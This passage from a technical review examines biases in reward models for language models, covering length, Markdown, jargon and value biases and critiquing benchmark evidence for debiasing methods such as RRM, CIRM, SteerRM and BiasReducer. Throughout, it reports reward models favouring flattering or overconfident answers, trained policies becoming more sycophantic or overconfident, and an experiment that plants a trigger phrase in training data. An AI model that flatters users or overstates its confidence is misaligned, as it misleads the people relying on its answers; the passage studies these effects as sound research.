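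Some of the MRMBench scores may not show that a reward model encodes the property being tested. Five reward models built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma all score exactly 90.9% on the easier complexity task. Classifiers that always gave the most common label would all get this score if that label made up 90.9% of the test items. The researchers say they balanced the labels, but the identical scores make that doubtful for this task.

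Huo and colleagues also measure how close an answer's hidden state is to typical states for each property, and they take a small distance as a sign that the reward relies on that property. The distance cannot establish this because it does not involve the weights of the last layer. It may still be useful in practice, since the policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5% when the researchers skipped training examples that were far from all the typical states.

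MRMBench scores also correlated above 0.8 with the quality of trained policies on each property. The ten reward models came from training two starting models on five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data could have improved both the classifier scores and the policies, so the correlation does not show that better encoding caused better policies.

### Comparisons with human preferences

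A reward model can weigh an attribute wrongly even if its average preference is close to neutral. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 20.9%. The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%.

GPT-4o wrote the initial answers and both rewrites. Unlike in the RATE study, it could see the question when rewriting. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Paid participants judged every attribute except vagueness, which three of the paper's authors judged because it required expertise.

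The pairs have two problems. The printed instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery, perhaps because of a copying error. If GPT-4o received that instruction, many of the supposedly unstructured answers would have kept their lists. The instruction for removing vagueness asks for more depth on one aspect, so the vague and precise versions differ in content as well as precision.

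The human labels are also noisy, especially for length. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% counts a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a split vote as two thirds. This implies that all three judges agreed on only about 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. Judges choosing at random between the two answers would be unanimous about a quarter of the time, or less often if some chose a tie. The overall preference for shorter answers is fairly clear, but the label on any single pair is weak evidence that a reward model ranked that pair wrongly.

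On sycophancy, people preferred the flattering version in about 50% of pairs, and the reward models' rate was similar. Prompted judges preferred it in about 75 to 85%. The reward models' result is consistent with the high rates of agreement with wrong suggestions in *One Bias After Another*, because a polite tone and acceptance of a false answer are different attributes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair had a list format, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the researchers' own rewritten pairs, the attributes had a mean correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

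The suggestion that reward models amplify slight patterns in their training data fits the evidence better for structure than for jargon. For jargon, the reward models' preference rate is 47.5%, below the 54.4% in the training data. However, the two rates come from different pairs, and jargon in the training data may accompany other qualities that labellers like.

### Values from the base model

Bias can come from pretraining as well as from preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models from the top 40 of the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. They had each model score lists of words as answers to 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had sorted the words into categories, including agency (individual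 goals such as freedom and success) and communion (relationships such as love and friendship).

The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's *d* of about 0.4). The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models, so the Llama-based models did not prefer agency overall. A second dictionary showed other differences. For example, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher.

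Every reward model scored the same words, so the quality of the words cannot explain why the two groups differ. The results do not show which group is closer to people's values.

The ten models also differ in their training, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 training steps, and then stayed about the same. With another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it took around 100,000 pairs or more.

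Even that may not be enough for other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 still differed from the other two after training on the largest amount of data. Two existing GRM models, built on Llama and Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its values.

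Christian and colleagues found the same differences in the word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models before any reward training, which supports their explanation. They did not train policies with the reward models, and one-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot use. How much the difference would affect, for example, a paragraph of advice is still unknown.

### Is length bias a measurement artefact?

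Reber and colleagues suggested that reports of length bias may be exaggerated, because ordinary comparisons mix length with other attributes. The later tests seem to disagree with this and with each other, but they used different reward models, answers and measures:

| | RATE | Test with human judges | School mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | FsfairX, ArmoRM, OffsetBias | Four trained on the earlier Skywork data | Three Skywork V2 models, AllenAI, DeBERTa |
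| Original answers | Film reviews, Reddit posts, HelpSteer answers | GPT-4o's answers to short questions | Solutions by Llama 3.1 8B |
| Instruction for the longer version | Change only the length | Change only the length | Add explanation and context |
| Rewritten versions | Both | Both | Only the longer one |
| Measure | Average change in reward | Share of pairs in which the longer version wins | Change in accuracy against a wrong answer |
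| Result | Some length effect in FsfairX, little in the others | 60.1%, against 33.7% for people | Up 34 points for DeBERTa, down 7 to 25 for the others |

The mathematics test supports part of the suggestion. On RewardBench 2, the rewards of the four newer models correlate positively with length (0.27 to 0.47), but the same models penalised the longer version of a correct solution. Much of the correlation probably comes from differences between prompts, since it almost disappears among 64 answers to the same mathematics problem (−0.02 to 0.03). On general chat questions, it ranges from −0.06 to 0.13. Someone who saw only the RewardBench 2 correlations would conclude that these models favour length, which is wrong for school mathematics.

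DeBERTa's length bias is not an artefact of this kind. Its scores correlate with length at 0.61 on RewardBench 2 and at 0.30 within mathematics problems, and lengthening only the correct answer raised its accuracy by 34 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues also found a preference for longer answers using RATE's own double rewrite, so some reward models still show length bias under better measurement.

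The results for the three Skywork V2 models, which appear in both RM-Bench and the mathematics test, are harder to reconcile. On RM-Bench they are more accurate when the correct answer is the more elaborate one, but in the mathematics test they are less accurate when it is longer. Markdown may explain some of this, since RM-Bench's most elaborate style includes it. The models may also give rewritten text lower scores. RM-Bench starts with elaborate answers and shortens them, while the mathematics test lengthens concise ones, so in both cases the version with the advantage is the original or closer to it. A second rewrite would remove much of this difference.

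The results could also depend on how much longer an answer becomes. A reward model might score an answer higher when it grows from 50 words to 100, but lower when it grows from 171 to 477. To test this, researchers could run all of these reward models on one set of answers, rewritten twice at several target lengths, treating useful detail and padding as separate attributes. Cohen's *d* would make the effects comparable across reward models, and human judgements of the same versions would help determine which effects are biases.

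## Benchmark scores as evidence that a bias was removed

Researchers have proposed many ways to remove such biases from reward models, and they often cite higher accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench as proof of success. But accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the bias, and a correction can go too far or strengthen a different bias.

### Training on answers to other prompts

In September 2024, Liu and colleagues published an early method called RRM (robust reward model). They add training pairs in which length and formatting don't help predict the label. For each prompt, they borrow answers from two other prompts chosen at random. Any answer written for the prompt, even one that labellers had rejected, counts as better than a borrowed answer. Two borrowed answers count as a tie.

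They began with 700,000 preference pairs, in which the chosen answer was longer about 60% of the time. After adding the borrowed answers that an ordinary reward model judged badly, they had 2.4 million examples in which length was much better balanced. Their accuracies on RewardBench were:

| | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
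| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Almost all of the rise in the average comes from Chat Hard, because the changes in the other three sections nearly cancel out. In many Chat Hard pairs, the rejected answer responds to a slightly different instruction. RRM's extra training pairs teach the reward model to reject answers to the wrong prompt, so the model could have improved on Chat Hard without becoming less sensitive to length.

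In another experiment, the researchers tested an attribute directly by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data, then training both kinds of reward model on it. They then added the phrase to a random 5 to 50% of a policy's answers and used each reward model for best-of-N selection. Because the phrase was unrelated to the quality of these answers, a reward model that ignored it would select answers with the phrase about as often as they occurred. RRM was less affected by the phrase than the ordinary reward model.

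When picking the best of 64 answers, RRM also selected much shorter ones than the ordinary reward model did, averaging 1,770 characters instead of 2,992, and the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 57.6% to 63.0%. These results are better evidence of a weaker length bias than the RewardBench average is, although a reward model that judged content better might also choose shorter answers.

Neither answer in the tie examples fits the prompt, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still favour longer answers among relevant ones.

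### Training on changes in quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Crome. A language model lists qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or conciseness, then improves one quality of a poor answer or worsens one quality of a good answer. The reward model trains on the original and changed answers as a preference pair.

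These rewrites can also change other attributes. In one example, making an answer about global warming more accurate also makes it longer. Crome therefore includes tie examples, which put two answers under an unrelated question. The two answers may be versions of the same text. The developers do not need to list suspected biases in advance, but the gap in RRM's tie examples remains.

Crome improved average RewardBench accuracy by up to 5.3%, with gains of up to 12.4% in safety and 7.1% in reasoning. Training on answers whose accuracy was deliberately changed should help a reward model recognise errors, which would raise these scores even if its preference for long answers stayed the same. The Crome paper also reports greater robustness on reWordBench, which is more relevant to bias. However, most reWordBench changes apply to both answers, so the benchmark can miss a bias that raises both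 answers' scores.

### Fixing neurons at their median

Other methods correct a finished reward model without retraining it. One is CIRM, which Shinoda and colleagues introduced in April 2026. It targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap between the answer and the prompt.

The researchers used 500 RewardBench items to find neurons whose activation rises or falls with one of these features. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activation of each of these neurons with its median over those 500 items. The neuron then has the same value for every answer, so it no longer carries information about the feature. CIRM changes 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX.

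The researchers compared CIRM with two corrections for length. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character. Locally weighted regression estimates how much of the reward length can predict, then subtracts that part. The table gives accuracies on RewardBench, stratified by length:

| | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 88.96% | 89.94% | 89.34% |
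| GRM with length penalty | 89.13% | 88.14% | 90.99% |
| GRM with regression | 88.71% | 90.62% | 88.35% |
| GRM with CIRM | 89.13% | 90.17% | 89.42% |
| FsfairX | 86.68% | 95.14% | 77.93% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 89.67% | 93.45% | 85.12% |
| FsfairX with regression | 90.08% | 93.45% | 85.95% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 86.80% | 95.25% | 78.02% |

GRM has the same overall accuracy with the length penalty as with CIRM. But the penalty lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points where the chosen answer was longer and raised it by almost as much where the chosen answer was shorter, while CIRM hardly changed either. The regression raised GRM's accuracy on the longer chosen answers and lowered it on the shorter ones.

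Shinoda and colleagues consider such trade-offs a weakness of the older methods and credit CIRM with avoiding them. However, removing a length bonus should produce a trade-off, because the bonus can only help accuracy where the chosen answer is longer. Gains in both groups must have another cause, such as better judgement of content.

CIRM's gains are also tiny. The published percentages fit groups of 885 and 1,210 pairs, which would mean that CIRM gave FsfairX a net gain of one correct pair in each group. The gap between FsfairX's two groups stayed at 17.2 points. The length penalty reduced it to 8.3 points and the regression to 7.5, and both raised overall accuracy by at least three points.

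On RM-Bench, an almost unchanged average hides a reversal:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.43% | 75.74% | 49.82% | 71.33% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 82.39% | 77.11% | 59.55% | 73.02% |
| FsfairX with regression | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% | 71.28% |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 88.95% | 75.74% | 49.04% | 71.24% |

Before the regression, FsfairX was 39 points more accurate when the correct answer was the more elaborate one. Afterward, it was 20 points more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one. The regression seems to have replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, although the Hard score alone would make it look like the most successful correction.

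The researchers also used the corrected reward models to label pairs of answers for DPO training. GRM scored the longer answer higher in 55% of the pairs before correction and in 26% with the length penalty, although the penalty changed its RewardBench accuracy by only 0.2 points. After training on the labels produced with the penalty, Gemma 2 wrote answers about 10% shorter than before DPO training.

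Its answers also contained more exclamation marks, averaging 0.66 each, compared with 0.50 after training with the uncorrected GRM. The increase is small and did not occur with FsfairX. Still, the pairs labelled with the penalty favoured exclamation marks less often than the uncorrected pairs did, so anyone looking only at the training labels would have expected a decrease.

FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63% of pairs both with and without CIRM, so a weaker preference for length cannot explain why Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.7% to 51.2% with CIRM. AlpacaEval has about 800 questions, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

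### Deleting Markdown features (SteerRM)

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 500 answers with Markdown and their plain-text copies. These are unusually clean counterfactual pairs because GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to remove the Markdown symbols without changing the words.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's hidden state into a long list of features, few of which are active at once, and then back into a hidden state. The researchers find ten features that are consistently more active for the Markdown versions and set them to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer.

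Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 points on Easy and 1.0 point on Normal. A weaker bonus for Markdown should produce this pattern. Both answers have the same style on Normal, so a large drop there would suggest that the reward models had become worse at judging content. The average gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 42 to 30 points, so elaborate answers still have a considerable advantage.

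Results for two of the reward models show why all three scores are necessary:

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 70.3% |
| With SteerRM | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| With direct subtraction | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% | 52.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 66.5% |
| With SteerRM | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% | 68.1% |
| With SteerRM, using features found in Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% | 60.0% |

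Direct subtraction skips the autoencoder and subtracts the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers. It gave Skywork by far the highest Hard score. But the Normal score fell almost to the level of guessing and the Easy score fell far below that level, so Skywork usually scored the plainer answer higher whether or not it was correct. Using features found in Skywork raised the Tülu model's Hard accuracy by 28 points but lowered its Normal accuracy by 10 points.

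Sun and colleagues define the bias as the difference in reward between an answer with Markdown and the same answer in plain text, which is the attribute effect. But their main results are accuracies on RM-Bench, whose styles differ in length as well as Markdown. Comparing the rewards of new Markdown and plain-text pairs before and after the correction would test more directly whether the bias was removed.

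They also ran a small test of politeness. Adding polite phrases to the rejected answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and their method raised it to 66.0%. A corrected model that penalised politeness would do well here too, since only the rejected answers had the added phrases. Adding the same phrases to the chosen answers would reveal such an overcorrection.

### Choosing edits for each dataset (BiasReducer)

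The method in *BiasReducer*, from September 2026, changes only the weights $w$ of the reward model's last layer. For each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, it finds a direction $C$ in the hidden state that varies with the attribute. It then computes new weights

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new weights have no component along $C$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of that component remains, and any value above 1 reverses it. For each attribute, the researchers choose the $\lambda$ that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy on a validation set by more than a fixed amount. The chosen $\lambda$ therefore need not bring the attribute's effect to zero.

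For a new dataset, the method selects the attributes that matter most to the rewards, without access to the labels. The average accuracies for five reward models were:

| | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Further training with an RRM-based method | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

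In the first two tests, the rejected answer is always the more elaborate or longer one, so a reward model that had learned to penalize long answers would score very well. The limit on lost accuracy guards against extreme overcorrection, but checking whether the preference had reversed would require scores on matching pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

The policy results are more convincing. The researchers trained two language models with the original and the edited version of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting answers:

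| | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Trained with original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Trained with edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Trained with original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Trained with edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

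The edited reward led to shorter and less sycophantic answers with no clear loss of quality. But one language model made all these judgements, and the table does not include factual accuracy or expressed confidence, the attributes that got worse in another experiment.

### When another bias takes over

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) examines whether suppressing one bias strengthens another. In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, and repeated each training run four times. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

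| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became slightly more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

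Some other attributes changed little or not at all. The policy was about as likely as before to give in to a user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Someone who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The researchers suggest that expressions of doubt take up words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a policy that has to be brief drops those expressions first. This fits the results, but the large fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, which is that shorter answers leave less room to work towards the right fact. The experiment shows that the penalty did harm, but not how much of the harm came from a preference for confidence.

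A benchmark could not have revealed these changes, because it scores a fixed set of answers and the damage appeared in the policy's own answers. The paper proves this more generally by constructing four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark data, but different starting policies. In one case, the correction succeeds. In another, it improves quality but shifts another bias. In the third, it shifts another bias without improving quality, and in the fourth, it lowers quality. Every possible benchmark score is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark uses the true quality of each answer.

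For example, suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for a long answer and 0.2 for a confident one, and a correction removes the length bonus. Policy P writes either a long hesitant answer or a short confident one. Policy Q writes either a long confident answer or a short hesitant one. Each policy is initially equally likely to write either of its two answers, all the answers are equally good, and $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier example of the ideal policy.

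| | Confident answers before training | After training, original reward | After training, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Policy Q | 50% | 98% | 88% |

For policy P, the two bonuses had cancelled each other out, so removing one left the other with nothing to offset it. For policy Q, the same correction reduced overconfidence. Testing the reward model alone cannot show which will happen, because the outcome depends on how length and confidence vary together in each policy's answers. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

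The paper also retests two published corrections, including the regression method that Shinoda and colleagues used for comparison. On AlpacaEval, the regression reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than the original correlations. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the overall correlation was the wrong measure of success. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

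### What a debiasing claim needs

Accuracy is still necessary. It is most useful when researchers report it separately for pairs where the attribute favours the chosen answer and pairs where it favours the rejected one, as Shinoda and colleagues do for length.

Supporting the claim that a bias was removed also requires measuring the target attribute's effect before and after the correction, on the same counterfactual pairs. The pairs should be relevant answers to real prompts, because the evidence from RRM and Crome has a gap there. Human judgements of the pairs can help decide whether the effect should be zero.

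The effect has to be compared with the overall spread of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, a length effect of 0.4 becomes 0.2, but the reward model's relative preferences have not changed. In training, halving the rewards has the same result as doubling the KL penalty, so the policy moves less from its starting point. Its answers may then be shorter only because it has learned less overall. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends reporting the scale of the rewards before and after the correction.

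Researchers should measure other attributes in the same way, especially those that tend to occur with the target attribute. The paper suggests measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In its sample of 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correction that favours short answers could therefore encourage sycophancy, although the length penalty in the GRPO experiment did not.

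Finally, researchers have to test the policy's own answers for quality and for each of these attributes, after best-of-N selection or training. The paper recommends at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. It found that none of 30 published works on reducing bias reported enough to establish success by this standard. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, either in their own results or in the retests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other attributes, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's quality. Even a study that met the standard could rule out substitution only for the attributes it measured.
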